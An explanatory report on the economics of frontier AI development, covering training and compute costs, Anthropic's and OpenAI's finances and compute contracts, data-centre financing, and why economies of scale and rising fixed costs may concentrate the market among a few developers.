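# Why a few companies build frontier AI, and what governments can do without building it

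## What is a frontier model, and in what sense is it made by an industrial process?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given time. The same model can draft a contract, correct a computer program and explain a tax form, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job each. Companies that train frontier models are called frontier developers. As of December 2026, three American companies lead: Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google with the Gemini 4 family. Meta comes close on some measures. The strongest Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM) and DeepSeek, are some months behind.

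Which model ranks first depends on whether the test measures success at specialist work or which answers people prefer. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on 206 difficult tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, Fable 5.2 scored 16.4% and the best Gemini 4 model scored 10.9%. But on Arena, a website where users vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google's models held the top three places in late November, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

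A moving definition is awkward for lawmakers, who need a threshold that companies can check in advance. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on frontier AI, covers models trained on broad data for many different tasks using more than 10^26 calculations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that later adjustments to a model count towards the total. Because the threshold is fixed while computing gets cheaper, it will eventually cover models that are no longer at the frontier.

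### The basic terms

A model is stored as a file containing a very long list of numbers called parameters, or weights. In *training*, a program sets these weights, so nobody writes the model's knowledge in by hand. The program gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the correct one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

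*Inference* is the use of the finished model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a person who asks an AI system to plan a trip and gets an itinerary. That person normally uses a larger product with a model inside it. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. The usual yardstick is the H100, a chip made by Nvidia, which at its peak performs just under 10^15 calculations a second. Companies hold a mixture of chips of different makes and ages, so analysts convert the whole stock into *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which houses much of Anthropic's computing,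 contains Amazon's own Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts them at around 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development.)

A *gigawatt of capacity* means that data centres can draw one gigawatt of electric power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The number of H100-equivalents per gigawatt has risen because newer chips do more computation with each watt. The same estimates imply about 500,000 per gigawatt in 2023 and 900,000 in 2025.

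People who quote the cost of "training" a model often mean the *final training run*, the single long computation that produces a released model such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (early 2025). *R&D compute* also includes the experiments beforehand, the generation of artificial training data, and the training of models that the company never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took only about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024.

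A hundred thousand H100s at peak speed would perform about 10^20 calculations a second. Real runs fall well short of the peak, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. Denain and Wu assume that the first stage of training runs at 15% to 35% of peak speed. At a third of peak speed, those hundred thousand chips would need about five weeks to reach the Californian threshold of 10^26 calculations.

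An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 are current examples, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge them capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). Customers of Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, send requests over the internet and receive answers, but never receive its weights.

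### From chips to customers

A frontier developer often rents its computing power and pays outsiders for part of its data. Its own staff design the experiments, run the training and do most of the testing.

Production starts with chips and memory. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone, while Google and Amazon also design their own. The processor needs very fast memory beside it, and memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The chips then need a data centre with cooling, fast connections between the machines and a large supply of electricity. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent chips and data centres together from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whereas Google and Meta mostly own theirs. SpaceX, which owns the competing developer xAI, also leases data-centre capacity to both Anthropic and Google, according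 to Epoch AI's survey of chip users.

Next, developers gather text, images and audio data from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. Some of this work is slow and manual, especially labelling examples, and developers commonly contract it out, sometimes to other countries. They also use existing models to generate artificial data, which reduces the manual work.

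Researchers then train small models to find out which data mixture, design and training method work best. They test the promising ideas again on larger models before using them in the main run, because a mistake that wastes days in a small model could waste months there.

The long first run is called pre-training. The model practises predicting what comes next in a vast body of material, such as how a sentence continues. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this simple process supplies most of a model's intelligence and that the other techniques mainly harness it. According to Epoch AI, the length of runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but it expects little gain from going beyond about nine months. A company that started later, with better chips and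 methods, could overtake a run that went on too long.

Pre-training produces a base model that has a great deal of knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant. Later training, called post-training, turns it into one. In one method, people compare or rate the model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer. In another, the model attempts practice tasks with checkable results, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing broken code, and a program rewards success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, lists solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful, honest and harmless assistant among the things models learn at this stage.

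Developers alternate between post-training and evaluations until the results meet their specification. Evaluations are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Developers may hire specialist firms to write the test tasks, much as Kan and colleagues drew on 14 data companies for theirs.

Release can mean keeping the model for the company's own staff, offering it through a website or a programming interface, or publishing the weights. For the closed models that lead today, release begins the last stage, serving customers, which has no end date. Every answer uses chips, so the developer needs data centres for as long as people use the product. Other companies can do part of this work. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI estimates that counting those machines might raise OpenAI's total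 compute by about a quarter.

### Scaling

Developers order so much hardware because larger training runs have predictably given better models, a pattern called scaling. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple power law links the training budget to accuracy on several popular tests, provided the amount of data grows in step with the size of the model. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in the budget shrinks the remaining shortfall (here the logarithm of accuracy, which is zero for a perfect score) by the same proportion. If the first tenfold increase removes a fifth of it, the next removes a fifth of what is left. A company can therefore train a few cheap models and use their results to estimate how a far more expensive one will score before paying for it. Data centres take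 years to plan and build, so companies place orders long before the model exists. OpenAI's internal forecast had its capacity growing from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than ten in 2027. The pattern has limits. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, by the commentator Parekh (2026), shows that OpenAI's own measure of prediction error hardly moved from late 2023 through 2025 and then dropped steeply in 2026. Nobody knew beforehand which new abilities would appear at which score. A growing part of recent gains also comes from post-training and longer reasoning during inference, rather than from the size of the first run.

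### How far the industrial comparison holds

Calling this an industrial process means that it needs a large fixed investment and specialised plant, divides labour among many kinds of worker, and produces output continuously. The comparison holds almost literally for investment and plant. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and then only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Servers are the largest part of the cost.

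The division of labour extends from electricians and data labellers to the researchers who choose what to train, and it now includes the models themselves. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). It is hard for an outsider to judge how much this speeds up the work. METR, an evaluation organisation, had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

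Output is continuous in the sense that customers draw on the service day and night. Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for other businesses, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, as Cloutier and colleagues report. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.)

The comparison with industrial production stops holding once a model is trained, because the developer can then copy the file at almost no cost. A steelworks needs more ore and coal for every tonne it makes. Running each copy of a model still takes chips and electricity, but the training does not have to be repeated. Anyone else who gets the file can copy it too, so a developer that publishes its weights cannot recall them.

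Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its file. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it cannot advance the frontier on its own, but it lets others follow more cheaply, which is a problem steelmakers don't have.

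Frontier models also go out of date within months. When Kan and colleagues launched GDPx on 1 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 12%. By 26 November both Anthropic and OpenAI had released models that scored higher. *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, by the programmer Willison (2026), describes Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as the important new releases of a year earlier. The gap between generations is plain in difficult specialist work. But in the late-November Arena ranking that IT之家 reported, the older Claude Opus 4.6 had the same score as the new Fable 5.2, which suggests that many users barely notice the difference on everyday questions.

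A developer's chips and expertise stay useful longer than any one frontier model. The chips that trained an outdated model can train its successor or run models for customers, and the staff keep what they learned from failed experiments. A government that acquired one finished frontier model would own something useful, but newer models would soon surpass it, and the government would need to keep producing new ones to stay at the frontier.

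### Three kinds of government

Governments differ widely in their power over this industry. A *host country* is the state under whose law a frontier developer operates, which today usually means the United States or China. It can pass laws that bind the company directly, demand documents and restrict what the company sells abroad. A data centre on its soil does not make a state a host country, because the company that owns the model may operate under another state's law.

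A *middle power* is a country, such as Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea or Canada, that has real economic weight but cannot match the United States or China in AI development. Some middle powers have capable developers. The models listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include Mistral 3.1 from France, Command A from Canada and EXAONE 4.0 from South Korea, though their developers are not among the current leaders. A middle power has a market that frontier developers want to sell to, and it usually has universities and public agencies that can test their products.

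A *smaller or poorer state*, such as Estonia or Malawi, has much less to bargain with. Estonia has advanced digital public services but too few people for any developer to depend on its business. Malawi also lacks money and reliable electricity. Language can make things harder, since models still tend to perform worse in languages that are scarce in their training data. Such a state will mostly accept the terms developers offer every customer, or download an open-weight model and find somewhere to run it.

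## What does it cost to develop a frontier model?

The cost of a frontier model can mean the final training run, all R&D compute, or the developer's whole budget, which also pays for staff, sales and the chips used to serve customers. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024 and about $5 billion on all R&D compute that year. The company's total costs in 2025 were $34 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors. Estimates of what OpenAI's models cost could therefore differ almost seventyfold, and only part of the gap would come from a year's growth.

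A regulator who wants to know which models will cross a legal threshold needs the cost of the final training run. A finance minister considering whether to start a frontier developer needs the whole budget, which also includes years of experiments before that run and chips and staff after it.

### The final training run

The best-known estimates come from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study by Epoch AI and Stanford University. A developer still has its chips when a training run ends, so counting their full price toward one model would greatly overstate its cost. The study instead counts only the value the hardware lost during the run.

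The researchers began with 276 models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023, and kept the 41 that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. For each one they estimated the purchase price of the chips and servers, and added about 23% for the network that joins them. For Google's chips, called TPUs, they estimated a production cost instead because TPUs had no public price.

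Next they assumed that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it, which is about 28% a year. They worked out what each chip was worth when the run started, and then applied this formula:

hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the 28% annual loss written as a continuous rate. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, each worth $40,000 including its share of the server and network. The hardware is worth $400 million, but the hardware cost of the run is only about $35 million. The last step adds the cost of electricity, which is the power the chips draw plus an allowance for cooling, multiplied by the hours and the electricity price.

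This method puts the cost of training GPT-4, released in March 2023, at $40 million, although its hardware cost about $800 million to buy. The cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using cloud rental prices instead gave a similar growth rate (2.5 times a year) but costs about twice as high on average, so the growth rate is more certain than the cost of any single model. If that growth continued, the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

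More recent estimates often start from the number of calculations instead. Denain and Wu divide that number by how many calculations a chip actually performs in an hour to get chip-hours, then multiply them by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00. By this method, a run at California's threshold of 10^26 calculations costs roughly $225 million if H100-class chips work at a quarter of their peak speed and rent for $2 an hour. The cost ranges from about $120 million to $560 million between the most and least favourable values in Denain and Wu's ranges, so an outsider who knows exactly how large a run was can still be wrong about its cost by a factor of two.

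### R&D compute

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing between experiments and final runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and most of their models are public. Denain and Wu could therefore estimate this split for both companies and compare it with their earlier estimate for OpenAI.

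| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

They matched each period of spending with the models released about one quarter later, since a company pays for most of a model's development some months before release. They converted each model's training compute into dollars as described above. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact rental price or how much of the chips' capacity was used, so they ran the calculation 50,000 times, drawing both values from plausible ranges.

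MiniMax's share is the least certain because it depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes spending on Hailuo experiments. Z.ai disclosed only the computing it bought from other companies, so its actual R&D compute was probably higher, which would make the share for final runs even smaller. Three companies are a small sample, but they differ greatly in size, and all spent most of the money on something other than the final run.

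This is a much lower share than people assumed a few years ago. Cottier and colleagues, drawing on older models such as GPT-3, assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. OpenAI's 9.6% implies a factor of about ten. The two are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI's figure measures spending and covers all of the company's research, including models it never released. Even so, quadrupling the cost of a final run will probably give much too low an estimate of what a developer spends on R&D compute today. The same caution applies to claims of very cheap training, such as DeepSeek's.

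### Anthropic's accounts

Epoch AI broke down one year of Anthropic's spending, using figures that The Information reported near the end of 2025. Of about $9.7 billion in expenses, $4.1 billion went to R&D compute, $2.7 billion to serving customers, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. MiniMax and Z.ai also spent about half their budgets on R&D compute (45% and 59%), but much less on serving customers, because they had few. Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2025 was $27 million.

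Better figures became available when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 26 October. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter figures on 2 November, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile based largely on the filing, puts compute and infrastructure costs at $18.8 billion for the first nine months, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter.

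These numbers resolve a contradiction in the press coverage. Some reports gave $9.7 billion for R&D compute in the first half of the year, and others gave $5.6 billion for all compute in the second quarter. The $5.6 billion is right. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that compute costs rose 77.4% between the second and third quarters. It puts the second quarter at $5.6 billion and leaves $3.4 billion for the first. Total compute for the half-year was therefore $8.9 billion, so R&D compute alone cannot have been $9.7 billion. That figure would make more sense as the whole research budget, including salaries.

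According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), most of the $8.9 billion went to R&D, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. The compute for serving customers therefore cost less than $3 billion, or at most about 18 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with 60 cents in 2025 on Epoch AI's figures. Some of that fall may come from different definitions, but a company that keeps most of its revenue after paying to run its model has a lot to spend on the next one.

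It also leaves about $6 billion for research and other uses. If Anthropic spent between 10% and 23% of that on final runs, as the three companies in the table did, its final runs in those six months cost between $0.6 billion and $1.4 billion. This is a guess at the scale and covers several models, but it's in line with the older forecast of billion-dollar runs by 2027.

Anthropic's total operating expenses reached $17.5 billion in the third quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Compute made up 56% of them. Staff cost $1.7 billion, including $1.1 billion in shares (Dina 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). A programme that matches employees' donations to charity added a further $2 billion in non-cash expenses. Researchers' pay used to be a much larger share of costs. Cottier and colleagues estimated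 that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs for GPT-4 and three other early models.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the one before. Customers wanted more compute than its long-term contracts could supply, so it bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, which according to its filing "currently costs significantly more". Its net loss was $23.3 billion. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) mistakenly attributes that loss largely to computing costs. According to Sacra, $21.9 billion of it was a change in the paper value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which used no cash. Over the first nine months, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

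Compute spending has grown very fast from a small base. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You compares third-quarter spending, close to $40 billion at an annual rate, with $433 million in all of 2023. He finds that spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's spending

OpenAI has published less. The journalist Ed Zitron released its audited accounts for 2025, and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The company had $13.1 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic would reach about $29 billion for 2026 if its fourth quarter only matched its third.

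Anthropic and OpenAI have accounted differently for sales of their models through cloud companies. When a cloud company such as Amazon sells access to Claude, Anthropic records the whole sale as revenue, pays for the computing and gives the cloud company a share. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the value of sales of its models through cloud companies and did not pay for the computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Its 2025 accounts therefore leave out the cost of some of the computing that ran its models.

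### Contracts for the years ahead

Both companies have also signed contracts for far more compute than they use now. Anthropic's first prospectus left the total blank, and published totals vary because they count different things. *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* (龙) summarises the lowest total cited here, which comes from The Information. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) draws on the October prospectus, as does Downing, while Parekh worked from reports of an earlier draft.

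| Total for Anthropic | Reported by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $517 billion | 龙, September | Publicly known deals since October 2025 for cloud rental, chips and data-centre leases, over about ten years |
| Up to $567 billion | Forlini, October | Planned spending on compute |
| Up to $750 billion | Parekh, October | Cloud contracts, more than $160 billion of chips through Broadcom, and up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
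| $800 billion | Downing, October | Contracts for Google's TPUs and for GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo, November | All purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure |

The last figure is Anthropic's own and the most complete, but it covers payments spread over many years. Only $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and about $447.5 billion before 2031. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. Some of it may never fall due, because $213.8 billion belongs to contracts that either depend on a condition, such as the supplier obtaining financing or a permit, or allow someone to withdraw.

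OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on compute up to 2030, according to 龙's article. This forecast covers a fixed period, so it should be compared with Anthropic's $447.5 billion, not the $895.4 billion.

### What a gigawatt costs

Most of this money pays for data centres, either directly or through rent. A typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and equip. Epoch AI estimates that running it costs $0.9 billion a year, so five years of operation would cost $4.5 billion, about an eighth as much.

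Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes two Anthropic deals that show roughly how the up-front cost divides between computers and data centres. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy TPU systems that need somewhat more than one gigawatt, so the computers cost up to $34.5 billion per gigawatt. Investors lent another $15.2 billion to build five data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computers, which comes to about $10.6 billion of debt per gigawatt for buildings and power equipment.

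Together these come to $45 billion, somewhat above Epoch AI's typical figure. The two figures would match if the TPU systems needed 1.25 gigawatts. Construction debt is also an imperfect measure of construction cost, because the builders may put in their own money. The debt ranges from under $8 billion per gigawatt at the Abernathy site to more than $13 billion at River Bend.

At 5.75%, the rate on the largest part of the TPU loan, interest on $38 billion starts at about $2.2 billion a year, more than twice the cost of operating the site. A developer that borrows at a higher rate than its rivals is at a disadvantage, even if it buys the same chips at the same price.

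### Could a lack of finance stop the growth?

Anthropic announced its plan for $50 billion of American data centres in November 2025, when its annual revenue was running below $9 billion, too little to pay for the plan. Even so, Epoch AI's August 2026 study found that lenders had supplied nearly all the money, much of it before revenue rose sharply.

The parties set up a separate company for the chips, which borrows from investors, buys the TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go to the lenders. If the payments stop, the lenders can take the machines, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of that $30 billion. They wanted 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which Broadcom's promise doesn't cover and which the company repays last. Google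 gives similar support for the data centres. Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies them to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack fails to pay.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, and the next deal supports that view. Dina reports that Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed on 26 October to fund a company that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. The lease is worth $63 billion, and Broadcom has again agreed to absorb losses if Anthropic defaults.

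However, this only shows that money is available when a large, profitable supplier shares the risk. Elon Musk wrote a day earlier that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres, according to Cape Fear Advisors. He is not neutral, since SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic and competes with the smaller cloud companies he was describing. But Anthropic also warns investors in the amended prospectus that some of its suppliers depend on borrowed money, and that if credit becomes scarce, capacity may arrive late, cost more or never come. Nscale, a British cloud company, has promised only its "best efforts" to find finance for its part. Supplier guarantees also concentrate the risk, because Broadcom would have to pay lenders just as it lost one of its largest customers.

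In the longer run, the lenders depend on Anthropic's customers. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about twice what falls due in the following year. After that, the contracts require an average of about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. To pay this and keep compute at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year. Sacra estimates that its annualized revenue was $80 billion in October.

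If Anthropic kept growing at the third quarter's rate of 47%, it would reach $200 billion within a year. But that rate was down from 144% the quarter before, and price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue. If revenue stayed at October's level, the contracts would cost more than Anthropic took in, unless it could get out of some of them. Most customers pay for what they use and can leave quickly, while the contracts for chips and buildings run for years. Anthropic could also raise money by selling shares to the public, which is the purpose of the prospectus, but shareholders' returns would depend on the same customers as lenders' repayments.

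## Why does this cost structure favour a few large developers?

A developer's bill for research, experiments and training is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Economists call this a *fixed cost*. The *marginal cost*, which is the cost of the chips and electricity needed to answer one more request, is tiny by comparison. Such an industry has *economies of scale*, meaning that a company's average cost per unit falls as it sells more.

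### How average cost falls with sales

The relationship is

AC = F/q + c

where AC is average cost, F is the fixed cost of development, q is sales and c is the cost of serving one unit. Developers sell subscriptions, tokens and other things that don't add up easily, so it helps to measure sales in dollars. AC is then the cost of each dollar of sales, and the developer makes a profit if it is below $1.

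Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on development and $0.15 on serving for every dollar of sales. These are hypothetical round numbers, though Anthropic's serving costs per dollar of sales were similar in early 2026.

| Annual sales | Development cost per dollar of sales | Serving cost per dollar of sales | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.6 billion | $6.25 | $0.15 | $6.40 |
| $8 billion | $1.25 | $0.15 | $1.40 |
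| $16 billion | $0.63 | $0.15 | $0.78 |
| $160 billion | $0.06 | $0.15 | $0.21 |

This developer breaks even at sales of about $11.8 billion. If customers spend $16 billion in total, one company can supply them at a profit, but two equal companies would each sell $8 billion and lose 40 cents on every dollar of sales. A company that already had all $16 billion in sales could also cut its prices by a fifth and still cover its costs, and a smaller rival could not match those prices.

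The advantage shrinks as sales grow. Increasing sales from $16 billion to $160 billion saves 56 cents per dollar of sales, but another tenfold increase saves less than 6 cents. A market that is very large compared with F therefore has room for several developers. How many developers a growing market can support depends heavily on whether F grows too.

### Many products, many users and the next model

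A company has *economies of scope* when it can make several products more cheaply than separate companies could. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) gives the example of a language model that can plan a holiday and find errors in computer code with only small adjustments. Sales of both products count towards q, but the company pays F only once.

Suppose three companies build separate models for lawyers, programmers and teachers. If each spends $10 billion on development and has $5 billion in sales, each spends $2.15 per dollar of sales, including $2 on development. One company that makes the same $15 billion in sales from a single model, and spends an extra $0.5 billion adapting it to each profession, spends about $0.92 per dollar of sales. A specialist could narrow this gap with a smaller, cheaper model, so the saving from sharing one model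 is greatest for work that needs frontier ability.

Economies of scope could extend well beyond software. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that if AI makes it cheaper to coordinate different lines of business, a few large firms might replace many specialised ones. It also cautions that a large firm need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers.

A developer with many users can also learn from them, because their requests show where the model fails and can become training data for the next version. If the better version attracts more users, the leader pulls further ahead. Vipra and Korinek consider this effect minor compared with economies of scale. *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), a later version of their paper, cites work by the economist Gans showing that companies that are behind can gain more from such data than the leader if extra data soon becomes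 less useful. Business customers have also been reluctant to let developers train on their data, according to *Up the Stack*, a 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapur on how AI companies might become profitable.

Korinek and Vipra describe another feedback loop that doesn't depend on customers. A developer whose staff have the best model for writing code and running research will make faster progress on the next model. If progress doesn't get harder too quickly, the leader could leave everyone else behind.

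Sales also help pay for the next model, though so far they have not always been enough. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) examined the four months in 2025 when GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship in *Can AI companies become profitable?* OpenAI earned about $6 billion from all its products in that time and spent about $4 billion on the computing that served users, which left about $2 billion. It had spent about $5 billion on R&D in the four months before GPT-5's release.

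At that margin, OpenAI would have needed about $15 billion of sales to recover the $5 billion. If serving had cost 15 cents per dollar of sales, $5.9 billion would have been enough. The comparison is rough, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge, because research costs can't be cleanly assigned to one model, and some of the work on GPT-5 will also have helped its successors.

*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why growth makes it harder to fund R&D from revenue. If a developer spends half its revenue on serving customers, it can serve them with half its chips, and the remaining revenue will pay for the other half, which it uses for R&D. But suppose it will need three times as many chips next year, and wants to use as many for R&D now as it will then use for customers. R&D alone would take one and a half times as many chips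 as it now has. The developer must find outside money, and lenders prefer companies that already have large revenues or a rich supplier behind them.

### When rivals keep raising the fixed cost

If F never changed, a growing market would gradually make room for more developers. A textbook model shows how many. Suppose N companies of equal size share a market with total sales of S. More rivals mean lower prices, so serving customers takes a bigger part of each dollar, and the model assumes that each company keeps only 1/N of its sales after serving costs. Each company sells S/N and has S/N² left for development. New companies enter until this only just covers F, which gives

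N = √(S/F)

With F at $10 billion, a market of $160 billion supports four companies and a market of $640 billion supports eight.

John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (2007, first published in 1991) presents a theory of what happens when companies choose F for themselves. A *sunk cost* is money that a company cannot get back if it leaves the market. Technology determines some sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest workable factory. Others are *endogenous*, meaning that companies decide how much to spend, usually on research or advertising, to win customers from each other.

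In a larger market a better product brings in more money, so each company has reason to spend more on improving its product. If F rises as fast as S, the number of companies stays the same. If every developer in the $640 billion market spends $40 billion, the market again has room for only four. Companies that can't keep up must leave or sell something cheaper.

Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry*, a study of Chile, explains that the result was surprising because many theories of competition predict that more firms enter as a market grows, whereas Sutton's allows a very large market to have only a few large firms.

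The theory applies only if buyers care a great deal about quality, and buyers of AI do. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) analysed sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to models from nearly every company. They estimate that raising a model's capability by one standard deviation multiplies its share of use by about fifteen, while halving its price multiplies it by only about 1.6. They warn that their method may understate the effect of price. This demand for quality may help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing their compute spending three- or fourfold a year.

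The theory fits AI less well in other ways. A developer that gives up can lease its chips to a rival, so only part of its spending is sunk, mainly the money spent on experiments, training runs and salaries. Rivals can also use distillation to copy some of what the money bought. Sutton's result puts a lower limit on concentration, but we can't infer from it whether the frontier will have one company or six.

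### The natural-monopoly argument

A *natural monopoly* is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two or more. Water pipes are the usual example, since a second network would roughly double the cost of reaching the same houses. In September 2023 Vipra and Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly. Besides scale and scope, they pointed to shortages of chips, data and skilled researchers, and to growing secrecy about how the best models work. Training several large models for the same tasks duplicates the cost, so in principle a single producer would be cheapest, but it could charge too much or neglect quality. Vipra and Korinek expected one or a few companies at the frontier and strong competition among developers of less capable models, where chips and skilled staff are easier to find.

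Vipra and Korinek propose combining competition policy with regulation. Competition authorities would keep the market open to new companies by examining mergers, exclusive deals with cloud companies and prices set below cost to drive out rivals. They would break companies up only as a last resort. Regulators would treat the top developers somewhat like electricity companies, and could require reliable service, safety audits, public information about models and equal treatment of similar customers. Vipra and Korinek are more doubtful about price caps, because a regulator rarely knows a monopolist's true costs, costs in AI change very quickly, and a cap that is too low discourages investment.

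GPT-4 was well ahead in 2023, but by the time of the paper's November 2024 revision, sixteen developers had released better models. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place in an earlier version of the Arena ranking within 17 months of its founding. Users preferred the top model's answer to the second model's only about 55% of the time, and many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of serving the models.

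Korinek and Vipra now described competition as fierce and treated concentration as a future risk. They noted that digital platforms had also gone through years of competition and heavy losses before a few survivors came to dominate. The rising cost of frontier models reduces the number of developers the market can support, while growing demand increases it. They could not say whether demand (S in the formula above) would grow faster than cost (F).

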